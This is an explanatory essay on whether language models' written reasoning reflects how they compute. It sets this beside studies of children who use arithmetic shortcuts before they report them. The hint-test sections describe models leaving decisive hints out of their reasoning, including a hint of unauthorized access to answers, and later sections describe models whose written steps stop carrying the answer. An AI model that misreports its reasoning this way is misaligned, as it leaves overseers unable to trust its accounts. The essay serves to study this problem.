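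The researchers trained probes to read the values of A and B from the model's internal activity, with a separate probe for each layer of the model and each position in the text. They used 10,000 problems to train the probes and 2,000 to test them, and no equation appeared in both sets. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Problem | Value | Before the model writes | While it writes |
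|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2+3 | B | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 17.9% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | C | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 18.1% | 100% |

The model had apparently not worked out A when it began to write. The other eight models gave similar results on the first type of problem, where the probes predicted A with 18–26% accuracy before writing and at least 93% during it. For five of the nine models, accuracy before writing was exactly 17.8%, probably because the probes detected no useful information and always predicted the most common digit.

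The figures of about 50% suggest that Qwen2.5-7B had partly worked out the first step while reading the question. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Kudo and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one problem into the model's run on another. Suppose they copy activity from a problem whose answer is 7 into a run on one whose answer is 6. If the model now answers 7, the replaced activity affects the answer.

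Replacing activity in the written steps often changed the final answer, while replacing it in the question had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B's early work on B had almost no influence on the "5" it later wrote for B. When it then wrote "A=1+5", it relied on the "B=5" just before and not on the earlier "B=2+3", so it seems to have used the written result instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of problems of the first type when it had to answer immediately, compared with 100% when it wrote out its steps. A model may therefore use its written steps even on problems it could have solved without them.

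The written steps did not always match the calculation. When the smallest model, Llama3.2-3B, wrote a wrong value, a probe had often detected the right one slightly earlier. The problems were also artificial, and the worked examples showed the models exactly how to set out their steps. On ordinary problems, without a prescribed format, the steps might be less closely tied to the calculation.

Kudo and colleagues tracked when each value appeared and what depended on it, but not how the model did each small sum, so their results are compatible with the 36+59 case. A model could write "36+59=95" as one step and use the 95 in the next, but still get the 95 by estimating the sum's size and looking up its last digit. The written steps would then faithfully show the intermediate results but not how the model adds.

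### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model doing multi-step arithmetic can hardly avoid writing down the results it needs, but in other tasks something can influence the answer without appearing in the text. Turpin and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by giving models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

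Later tests put a hint in the question. Suppose a model answers D, but switches to C when the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. Further training that rewarded Claude for correct answers at first made it mention the hints it used more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

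*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints, and the hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. When a hint changed its answer, Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted how often it mentioned the hint better than its size did.

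A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a short summary and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These rates also depend on who or what judges the reasoning. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of judge alone can't explain the difference between 25% in 2025 and 89.9% in 2026, but it may explain smaller differences between studies.

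Hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for similar problems without them. They wrote 7,400 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and had models answer each question ten times. On some pairs, a model regularly answered yes to both questions or no to both, and gave plausible reasons each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave different release dates for the same film, which supported a yes to both questions.

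By Arcuschin and colleagues' criteria, this happened on 16.3% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode, 5.3% for R1 and 3.2% for Claude with a short period of extended reasoning. They think the models often settled on an answer first, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning could be faithful and the facts wrong.

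### Whether hint tests overstate the problem

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* made two main objections to the 2023 tests. One is that people's explanations also leave out much of what influenced their decisions, because people don't know all of it and a full list would be far too long. The other is that a model may not need written reasoning to answer an easy question. Suppose someone forced you to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then let you name the main language of Paris yourself. You would probably say French, even though that contradicts what you were forced to say. Some tests would count a model as unfaithful for doing the same.

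The first objection is weaker for hint tests than for explanations in general. Researchers count only cases in which adding the hint changed the answer, so a model that doesn't mention the hint is usually leaving out a decisive influence rather than one of many minor ones. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can't match every detail of the internal calculation, but they expect it to include the causes that matter for the conclusion.

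The second objection is stronger. Anthropic concedes that its questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, and that hiding reasons might be harder for models on difficult tasks. Kudo and colleagues' findings fit this, since their models wrote down the intermediate results they needed. But Bürger and colleagues found that models left out the influence of a patient's sex even when they needed the reasoning to reach their diagnosis. A difficult task may force a model to write down the intermediate results it needs later, but not everything that influenced them.

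Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They gave three small models hinted questions, and the usual test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. When they replaced the whole chain of thought in these cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one setting. The reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

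They also had the models write many chains of thought for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor's hint was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b, but below 0.5 for the other two models. Writing more chains made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds. If each chain has a chance *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

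*1 − (1 − p)¹⁶*

which reaches 0.9 when *p* is only about 13%. Someone who checks a model's work usually reads one chain of thought, not 16.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can change what the model argues, and through that its answer, without being mentioned in the reasoning. They see this as evidence that the reasoning isn't just an excuse for an answer the model has already chosen. Haiku's cosine was a similar case. The suggested answer led it to write 0.8, and multiplying 0.8 by 5 gave 4. The written step helped produce the answer but misled the reader about where the 0.8 came from.

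Much of the dispute is therefore about what faithfulness should mean. The critics are right that written steps can still contribute to the answer when they leave out a hint. But for someone who wants to know why a model chose an answer, omitting the deciding reason is a serious failure, even if every written step contributed.

### Comparison with a child who misdescribes a sum

Haiku's mistake resembles that of the children who said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. Both gave the right answer and then described a more conventional method than the one they had used. The descriptions sounded reasonable, and researchers could tell they were wrong only from the children's counting aloud and the model's internal activity.

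The children and Haiku probably described the wrong method for different reasons. The children may have named their usual method out of habit, but Haiku may never have used carrying internally, and its description probably comes from explanations people wrote. The children were also changing strategies at the time, and nothing suggests that Haiku was.

Adults who add 3+2 may be a closer parallel, if some of them really do count too fast to notice. But they would mistakenly leave out steps they had taken, whereas Haiku described steps it apparently hadn't taken.

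The evidence about children is also much broader. Siegler compared children's reports with their solution times over many trials and found that most reports fitted the times, which makes the exceptions informative. For Haiku there is one published exchange about one sum, so nobody knows how often it explains its addition accurately. Researchers could ask it about hundreds of sums, including ones like 32+45 that need no carrying, and check whether its descriptions ever change when its method does.

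## Second graders who use a shortcut before they report it

Siegler and Jenkins could catch inaccurate reports only from children who counted aloud. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, used a task that can also reveal them in children who work silently. To solve 18+5−5, a child can add 5 and then subtract it, or notice that the fives cancel and say "18" at once. Second graders are so much faster with the shortcut that their time on a single problem usually shows which method they used.

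### Why 18+5−5 is a useful problem

Psychologists call 18+5−5 an inversion problem because subtracting 5 undoes adding 5. They compare it with standard problems such as 18+5−7, which begin the same way but have no such shortcut.

Siegler and Araya (2005), in *A Computational Model of Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discovery*, credit this technique to Bisanz and LeFevre, who in 1990 gave both kinds of problem to first, second and fourth graders and to adults. They varied the size of the number added. A larger number takes longer to add and subtract, but it doesn't slow someone who uses the shortcut. They also found an intermediate method called negation. On 18 + 5 − 5, a child using negation counts up on five fingers to add the 5, then puts all five down at once and says "18".

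Second graders take roughly one second per count, so the number of counts gives an idea of how long each method takes:

| Problem | Computing every step | Negation | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18+3−3 | 6 counts | 3 counts | none |
| 18+5−5 | 10 counts | 5 counts | none |
| 18+8−8 | 16 counts | 8 counts | none |
| 18+5−7 | 12 counts | not possible | not possible |

Every age group solved inversion problems faster than standard ones. But only around 40% of the children used the shortcut, though all were learning to add and subtract at school. Watchorn, Bisanz and colleagues (2014), in *Development of Mathematical Knowledge in Young Children*, note that many children still fail to apply the principle to written problems at age 10. Researchers can therefore find plenty of second graders who haven't yet discovered it.

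### Eight weekly sessions

Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. They assigned these children at random to two conditions and saw them once a week, eight times in all:

| Session | Blocked condition | Mixed condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 7 | 10 inversion, 10 standard | 10 inversion, 10 standard |
| 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 20 inversion | 10 inversion, 10 standard |
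| 8 | inversion, standard and new types | inversion, standard and new types |

The shortcut worked on some of the new types, such as 18−5+5, but not on others, such as 18+5+5.

After each problem, the children said how they had solved it. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, gives the rules for combining what they said with how long they took. In simplified form, they are:

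| | Child claims to have computed | Child describes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within 4 seconds, no visible computation | unreported shortcut | reported shortcut |
| Slower answer | computation | slow shortcut |

The researchers counted negation separately, using what they saw and what the child said.

Siegler and Stern call the unreported shortcut "unconscious." Siegler and Araya explain that they count a strategy as unconscious if the person cannot put it into words. The experiment directly shows that the children did not report the shortcut, but not whether they could have.

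The experiment tested the idea that every strategy has a level of activation, which rises when the strategy proves useful, and that a child needs a higher level to report a strategy than to start using it. If so, children should use the shortcut before they report it. In the blocked condition, where every problem allows the shortcut, activation should rise faster, so children should use the shortcut sooner and report it after fewer further problems.

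### Fast answers and late reports

The results fit these predictions. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported it. Solution times averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first unreported shortcut and 2.7 seconds on the trial with the shortcut. Times did not change again when the children began to report the shortcut, so only their description of their method changed at that point.

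In the blocked condition, 80% of the children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it. On about 80% of the three trials just before their first report, children answered fast but claimed to have computed the answer, compared with 9% of trials across the whole study.

Many children went back to computing the answer when they returned a week later. In the session after they had first reported the shortcut, fewer than 35% of children in the blocked condition used it on any of the first four trials. By the end of the session, more than 90% were using it again. Most of those who resumed it first had another period of using it without reporting it.

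Over the whole study, the children's reports were fairly accurate. They did not match the solution times on about 12% of inversion trials in each condition. In the blocked condition, 9% of trials were unreported shortcuts and 3% were slow shortcuts, in which the child reported the shortcut but answered slowly. In the mixed condition, 3% were unreported shortcuts and 9% were slow shortcuts. Some of the mismatched reports were still largely right, because in a slow shortcut the child had usually started to add, then stopped and said "18".

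The reports were 88% accurate overall, but the errors were concentrated in the few trials on which the strategy was new. Those trials matter most to someone who wants to know whether a method has changed.

### A simulation in which reports come late

Siegler and Araya built a computer program, SCADS*, to show how this kind of lag could arise. It extends SCADS (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation), an earlier program that reproduced how children discover the min strategy. SCADS* starts with the ability to add and subtract and the rule that any number minus itself is 0.

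At first the program works through 18+5−5 from left to right. With practice, computing takes less of its limited capacity, and it can use the rest to interrupt itself and choose a strategy again. Spare capacity is greatest near the end of a problem, so the first interruptions come when the program has already worked out 18+5 and reached the last number. It then switches to 5−5=0 and 18+0=18, which looks like negation to an observer.

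Each success makes the program more likely to use the shortcut when it is processing that part of the problem, and this effect gradually spreads to the numbers further left. The program interrupts its computing earlier and earlier, until it compares the last two numbers before adding anything and so uses the shortcut from the start. Many small changes can therefore produce a sudden drop in solution time. The program has only two procedures, computing and the shortcut, but it produces all five patterns of behavior that Siegler and Stern had counted as separate strategies.

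A separate rule decides whether the program can report a strategy. As Siegler states it in the 2006 paper, the program can do so when

*number of uses × mean duration > threshold*

The reasoning is that people find it easier to describe a process that takes longer or that they have repeated more often. Suppose the threshold is 10, computing takes 12 seconds and the shortcut takes 2.5 seconds:

| Number of uses | Computing (12 seconds) | Shortcut (2.5 seconds) |
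|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | 36 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 48 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 12.5 |

The program can report computing after a single use. The shortcut reaches 10 on its fourth use but exceeds it only on the fifth. Five uses could take as few as five problems in the blocked condition, but would take about ten in the mixed condition, where only half the problems allow the shortcut.

The actual program is less regular than this, because its threshold varies randomly from trial to trial. The 2005 chapter also gives the rule slightly differently, using the duration of the longest single operation instead of the strategy's mean duration. In both versions, a quick strategy needs more uses than a slow one.

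Siegler and Araya ran the program 50 times, varying features such as how fast it learned so that each run could stand for a different child. They compared the results with the children's:

| | Children | SCADS* |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used the shortcut without reporting it | 93% | 81% |
| Ever used and reported it | 91% | 100% |
| Unreported shortcuts on the three trials before the first report (blocked) | 80% | almost 60% |
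| Unreported shortcuts in the whole study (blocked) | 9% | 7% |
| Shortcut use in session 6 (blocked, mixed) | 69%, 25% | 73%, 26% |
| Shortcut use in session 7 (blocked, mixed) | 34%, 32% | 47%, 34% |

The program differed most from the children in the lag between using the shortcut and reporting it. On 30% of runs in the blocked condition, the program reported the shortcut the first time it used it. Siegler and Araya think the random threshold was sometimes too low.

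The match is less impressive than the table suggests, because the program was designed to reproduce this experiment's findings. Its designers added the reporting rule to explain why the children's reports came late, although they did not adjust the program's settings to get the closest possible fit. The simulation therefore shows that such a rule could produce the children's behavior, but it does not show that children's minds contain one.

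The rule is also hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Simon's argument that practice makes a process harder to report, because in SCADS* every use makes it easier. If adults really do solve 3+2 with a count that takes a tenth of a second, then under the rule, with a threshold of 10, they should have been able to report it after about 100 uses, which most people reach in childhood. Perhaps repetition makes a strategy easier to notice at first and harder once it is automatic, but SCADS* includes only the first effect.

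### Whether the time limit creates the result

The experiment depends on the claim that a second grader can't compute the answer in 4 seconds. The solution times support this, since about 92% of them were either 4 seconds or less or 8 seconds or more. If children had only become faster at computing, many more times should have fallen between 4 and 8 seconds.

Siegler and Araya add that children visibly computed on 80% of the trials classed as computation and on none of those classed as the shortcut. The zero is uninformative if the researchers applied the rules in the 2006 paper, which exclude any trial with visible computation from the shortcut category. The 80% is more useful because it suggests that an observer can usually tell when a second grader is computing, so a long run of silent, motionless computations would be surprising.

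The definitions also partly explain the fall from 12 seconds to 2.7. A trial counts as an unreported shortcut only if it takes 4 seconds or less, so the average for those trials can't exceed 4 seconds. A child who guessed or happened to remember the sum would also produce one fast trial, but should have gone back to slow answers on the next problem. In the blocked condition, most children kept giving fast answers over the next three trials, which the definitions don't require.

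The time limit also affects what counts as a report. A child who took 5 seconds and described the shortcut had reported it in the ordinary sense, but the researchers classed this as a slow shortcut. In the mixed condition, most children used the slow shortcut before their first reported shortcut, so some may have described the shortcut earlier than the classification indicates. This problem hardly arises in the blocked condition, where children either never used the slow shortcut or used it only after they had reported the fast one. The blocked condition is therefore better evidence that children used the shortcut before they reported it.

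### Whether the children knew what they were doing

Even if the children used the shortcut, they may have known they were using it and said otherwise. Schools teach children to work sums out, so saying "18" without doing any arithmetic might feel like cheating to a seven-year-old.

Siegler and Araya reply that the same children almost always reported the shortcut three to five trials later in the same session, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had thought it unacceptable. *Unconscious Insights*, a short article on the experiment, uses the same fact to argue that the children already had the words to describe the shortcut.

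The reply works well against the vocabulary explanation, because a child is unlikely to learn the necessary words within five problems. It works less well against embarrassment, because a child might try the shortcut a few times, see that the experimenter doesn't mind, and then admit to it. But embarrassment wouldn't explain why children went through another spell of using the shortcut without reporting it a week later, when they had already told the experimenter about it and nothing bad had happened.

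An experiment on addition also suggests that children don't necessarily disapprove of methods that save work. In 1994, Siegler and Crowley had five-year-olds watch a puppet add in different ways and judge how smart each way was. Children who did not yet use the min strategy, which is counting up from the larger number, rated it slightly higher than counting from one, the method they used most often. They gave a much lower rating to an incorrect method that counted the first number twice. A similar test with 18+5−5 would show whether second graders think of the shortcut as smart or as cheating.

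Habit may be a more serious alternative explanation. By the time they discovered the shortcut, the children had explained at least 20 problems, usually by saying that they had added and subtracted. Some may have repeated this answer without thinking about the problem they had just solved. They could then have reported the shortcut if they had considered the question, so it would be wrong to call the shortcut unconscious.

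An experimenter could test this by following a fast answer with a more specific question, such as "What did you get when you added the 5?" A child who had computed would have 23 ready, while one who had used the shortcut would have to work it out and might then realize they had never added anything. If most children corrected themselves, habit would be the better explanation. If they worked out 23 and still insisted they had done that addition the first time, they probably didn't know how they had got the answer.

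It is also unclear how much the children understood. In the last session, children from the blocked condition used the shortcut on 65% of the new problems where it worked and 66% of those where it didn't. On a problem like 18−5−5, they would often have said "18" when the answer is 8. Children from the mixed condition used it less, on 38% of the problems where it worked and 28% of those where it didn't. Many children may have learned to look for two equal numbers and then say the first number in the problem, without checking the signs.

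The order of the problems mattered in a similar way. Children in the blocked condition used the shortcut on 69% of inversion problems in session 6, but on only 34% in session 7, when standard problems were mixed in again. *How we use what we learn in Math* suggests that an abstract understanding of a principle helps people use a shortcut flexibly when it applies to only some problems. By that standard, few of these children had fully understood inversion.

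This weakens the claim that the children had an unconscious insight, but not the finding about their reports. Looking for two equal numbers and answering with the first number in the problem still differs from adding and subtracting, and children who did the former said they had done the latter. Siegler and Stern therefore provide strong evidence that reports can lag behind a change of strategy, but weaker evidence about why. Habit could explain at least part of the lag.

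### Paired problems as a test for a hidden shortcut

In this experiment, a single solution time was often enough to identify the method because young children compute so slowly. An adult might compute 18+5−5 in 2 seconds, so a 4-second limit wouldn't distinguish computing from using the shortcut. Comparing the adult's times on 18+5−5 and 18+5−7 would still work. If someone becomes much faster on inversion problems but not on standard ones, general practice can't be the reason, because it should help with both.

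Such comparisons can work without strategy reports. Luwel and Verschaffel (2008), in *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence*, asked people how many colored blocks a grid contained. With 20 blocks in a grid of 100 squares, the sensible method is to count the blocks. With 80 blocks, it is quicker to count the 20 empty squares and subtract. Someone who always counts blocks takes longer as the number of blocks grows, while the times of someone who switches methods rise up to some number of blocks and then fall. Luwel and Verschaffel looked for this turning point in each person's times by fitting one straight line to the rise and another to the fall.

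Their method avoids a fixed time limit, but it needs many trials from each person and shows only where in the range of problems a person switches. Unlike Siegler and Stern's, it can't identify the trial on which someone discovered the subtraction method.

Comparisons between groups of problems can also miss a shortcut that only some people use. *Spontaneous Usage of Different Shortcuts Based on the Commutativity Principle* compared booklets of addition problems that allowed a shortcut with similar booklets that did not. One shortcut was to start with numbers that make ten, such as adding 4 and 6 first in 4+7+6. Third graders, seventh graders and university students were reliably faster on the booklets that allowed this, but the benefit for fourth graders was not statistically significant. Children are unlikely to lose the shortcut in fourth grade and regain it later, so the average over a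 whole booklet was probably not sensitive enough to detect it.

Researchers could use paired problems with language models too. Time would tell them little, but they could make the model answer immediately and compare its accuracy on problems such as these:

| Problem | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4,718+3,962−3,962 | 4,718 | whether the model does better when a shortcut exists |
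| 4,718+3,962−3,957 | 4,723 | how well it computes without one |
| 4,718+3,962+3,962 | 12,642 | whether it repeats the first number when two others match |

If a model gets nearly all problems of the first type right but few of the second, it is probably not computing its answers to the first type, even if its chain of thought, when allowed, sets out the addition and subtraction in full. The third type matters because of what happened in session 8. A model that answers 4,718 to the third type has learned to spot matching numbers but has not learned that subtraction undoes addition.

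Researchers could use a series of checkpoints to find out when the gap between the first two types appears and when, if ever, the written steps begin to mention the shortcut. The children's results give little reason to expect the steps to mention it quickly. An experimenter asked the children how they had solved each problem, and they could notice that they were no longer doing what they said. A model rewarded only for correct answers has no comparable reason to revise its description.

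## Small models whose written steps stop carrying the answer

A language model can change how it reaches its answers while its written work stays the same. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) reports this change in small models trained on one kind of arithmetic problem. Early in training, the models calculated each answer from the step they had just written. Later, some of them calculated it from the question instead but still wrote the step, much as the second graders kept describing additions they no longer did.

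### An arithmetic task with one written step

The models were transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but with only three layers. Each training example had a question, one written step and an answer:

*2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96*

The answer is 96, not −1, because the task uses arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again at 0 after 96, as hours start again after 12. The models learned to predict the next token in two million such examples, without any reward for correct answers.

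Wang and colleagues put errors into the examples to imitate the mistakes and ambiguity in ordinary text. In some questions, they replaced one of the two factors with a random number. In some written steps, they replaced the first number, which could turn the example above into 2×9−19 → 50−19 → 96. They never changed the final answer. If 1% of questions and 10% of steps contain errors, a model can get about 90% of answers right by calculating from the step and about 99% by calculating from the question. But calculating from the question is harder to learn because it takes two operations instead of one.

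### The altered-step test

When the written step is correct, both strategies lead to 96, so the text can't show which one a model used. The researchers therefore changed the step and let the model continue. Suppose a model has written 18−19 and someone replaces the 18 with 50:

| Model's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 31 | the model calculated from the altered step, since 50−19=31 |
| 96 | the model calculated from the question and ignored the step |
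| another number | the model used neither one alone |

Wang and colleagues did this with 1,000 problems at a time, using random replacements, and calculated the share of problems for which the model's preferred answer stayed the same. The closer this share is to 1, the less the answer depends on the step. The share doesn't distinguish an answer of 31 from one of, say, 7, so they also compared the model's probabilities for all 97 possible answers with those of an ideal model that used only the step or only the question.

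The test works only if altering the step should change the answer. That is always true of subtraction, but not of another task the researchers used, with questions of the form (a−b)×c modulo 38. When *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, and when *c* is 19, half of all alterations leave the answer unchanged. A model that followed every step would therefore keep its answer on about half of the problems where *c* is 0, 2 or 19. This makes the results on these problems weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that models skip the written step more often there because the problems offer a shortcut.

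### When models follow their steps

If the training examples contained no errors, a model could get every answer right by using the written step or by working from the original expression. The models used the written step, and their answers nearly always changed when the researchers altered it. Wang and colleagues think this is because training favors the simpler of two equally accurate rules, and 18−19 is simpler than 2×9−19.

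The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. First, they made the questions longer, as in (a+b)×c−d, so that the written step saved more work. It then took more errors in the steps before the models started to skip them. Second, they put the simpler expression before the full question instead of after it. The models still relied on the simpler expression, so they weren't using it just because it was next to the answer.

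As the researchers added errors to the steps, the models went on following them for a while, even when the steps were slightly less reliable than the questions. Beyond a certain error rate, they changed sharply. Three combinations show the range:

| Errors in questions | Errors in written steps | What the model used by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | the step |
| 10% | 10% | both, with no clear answer when they disagreed |
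| 1% | 10% | the question |

In the last case, the steps were wrong ten times as often as the questions, so skipping the steps was the sensible strategy. Wang and colleagues warn that long training on written reasoning may make that reasoning less faithful. Their experiments support this only where the steps are less reliable than the questions. In a blog post, co-author Yiqiao Zhong suggests that training on accurate steps may turn models that match patterns into models that reason from one step to the next, but says he hasn't tested this beyond the artificial task.

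### Signs of the change

The researchers trained each model for 62,500 updates (small adjustments to its internal connections) and tested it after every 1,000. When 1% of questions and 10% of steps contained errors, the model learned the format within the first 1,000 updates. It then began to calculate from the written step and reached about 90% accuracy.

In the mixed phase that followed, the model gave the answer that the question and the step led to if they agreed. If they disagreed, it spread its probabilities almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Finally, it began to calculate from the question alone, and its accuracy rose to about 99%.

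Accuracy hardly changed in the mixed phase, because when the two disagree, the step is usually the wrong one and the model loses few correct answers by hedging. Training, however, doesn't respond to accuracy directly. It reduces the loss, which for each token is

*loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)*

A confident wrong answer therefore costs more than a hedge. In ideal versions of the three strategies, the average loss on the answer would be roughly:

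| Strategy | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate from the step | 90% | 0.78 |
| Compare the two and hedge if they disagree | 89% | 0.50 |
| Calculate from the question | 99% | 0.10 |

In the second row, the question and the step disagree in about 11% of examples. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 97 numbers has a loss of ln 97, or about 4.57, on each of these examples, which adds about 0.50 (0.11 × 4.57) to its average loss. A model can therefore lower its training loss by changing strategy without getting any more answers right.

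In the experiment, most sharp falls in loss coincided with a change of strategy. The model's uncertainty, measured on chains it had written itself, rose during the mixed phase and then fell again. The difference in its internal activity between examples whose question and step agreed and examples where they disagreed was also largest during that phase. Wang and colleagues see this as an early form of self-checking. The model did compare the two, but the comparison only made it less certain, and the internal difference shrank once the model had learned to answer from the question.

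These signs don't always appear. A model with five layers passed through the first phases so fast that its uncertainty showed no rise, although the rise returned on a harder version of the task. Even with the same error rates, models trained on different random samples changed at different times, and some ended with different strategies. The written work gives a clue only when a step is wrong, because a model that skips that step can still get the right answer.

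### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Researchers studied how strategies form inside networks before they applied the idea to written steps. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training sum right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking."

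By taking the finished network apart, Nanda and colleagues found that it added numbers by turning them into rotations, as a clock hand does when 10 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 1 o'clock. It used five rotation speeds at once. The score it gave each possible answer *c* was roughly the sum of

*cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)*

for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, all five terms equal 1 and add up to 5. For an answer one too high or too low they mostly point the other way, and the total is about −2.

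Once the researchers knew the five speeds, they tested earlier versions of the network to see how well each did with only these five components, and how badly it did on the training sums without them. The network memorized the training sums until about pass 1,400. From 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation method gradually developed, but accuracy on new sums barely changed. That accuracy jumped between 9,400 and 14,000, while the network was losing its memorized answers, so the sudden improvement was the last part of a long change.

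The researchers had to know the finished method before they could look for its beginnings, a drawback that the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task and can't predict when a jump will come. A researcher needs less knowledge to use the altered-step test, because they only have to work out which answer each strategy would give.

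Networks can also learn different methods for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks trained on addition modulo 59 rotate as described above, while others place the two numbers on a circle and take the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. But the midpoint of any two opposite numbers is the center, so it is the same for 1 and 7, which sum to 8, as for 2 and 8, which sum to 10.

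Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. The midpoint network's confidence in the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were, while the rotating network's depended on it much less. Overall accuracy was less informative, because the midpoint network combined several circles that compensated for one another's errors. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The two methods handle nearly opposite numbers differently, so these sums help distinguish them, as 24+3 helps distinguish children's methods.

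In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods are versions of a single, more general procedure. Each neuron narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the right answer is the number those groups share. Both descriptions can be correct, just as counting from one and counting up from the larger number are both counting. For grading written work, the important difference is whether the answer depends on the step.

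### Other changes of strategy during training

Models don't always follow their steps early in training and skip them later. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to the reverse. Its models learned facts about 1,000 invented individuals, then answered questions such as which of three was the tallest after writing down each one's height. Early in training, some of their right answers came with incorrect steps. With more training, the right answers came with correct steps.

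Pengmei and colleagues think the models found shortcuts to the answer before they learned to follow the steps. Guessing could explain part of the gap, since one guess in three is right whatever the steps contain. On sorting problems, the researchers also gave partial credit for answers but not for full solutions, which widens the gap. But the later agreement between steps and answers fits Wang and colleagues' results, because the steps in these training examples contained no errors, so ignoring them would have helped the models less.

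*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another change of strategy. Transformers often first learn to work out a task from examples in the prompt, but after much more training they may switch to a solution stored in their weights.

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) studied models that learn to reason without writing. One training method first teaches a model to write its steps, then replaces them one by one with internal states that nobody can read. In each problem, the model had to decide which of two items could be reached through a chain of connections. They edited 405 problems so that the other item became the right answer, and tested every checkpoint on the same pairs of original and edited problems.

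As the model's second and third steps disappeared, its accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But among the problems it got right, the share on which it switched to the new answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model was reasoning better.

Jin and colleagues also tested what caused the fall. When they delayed replacing the third step by six epochs, the fall came six epochs later, so longer training alone wasn't responsible. The result doesn't hold for every kind of problem. On school mathematics, the internal states mattered less and less to a model that chose between two answers, but more and more to one that had to produce the number.

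*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) followed an 86-million-parameter model as it learned from worked solutions in Indonesian. The solutions used GASING, a teaching method that works from left to right. For 36+59, it adds 3 and 5 to get 8, adds 6 and 9 to get 15, and carries the 1 to raise the 8 to 9, which gives 95.

At several checkpoints, the researchers blocked the model from using parts of its written work. Even before its accuracy had risen much, the model did worse on a step when they blocked an earlier result it needed than when they blocked an irrelevant one. It had learned how the steps connect, but it still got many of the small sums wrong. As these errors became rarer, its accuracy on final answers rose from under 10% to about 60%, and ended above 80%. Over the same period, probes became better at reading the result of each small sum just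 before the model wrote it.

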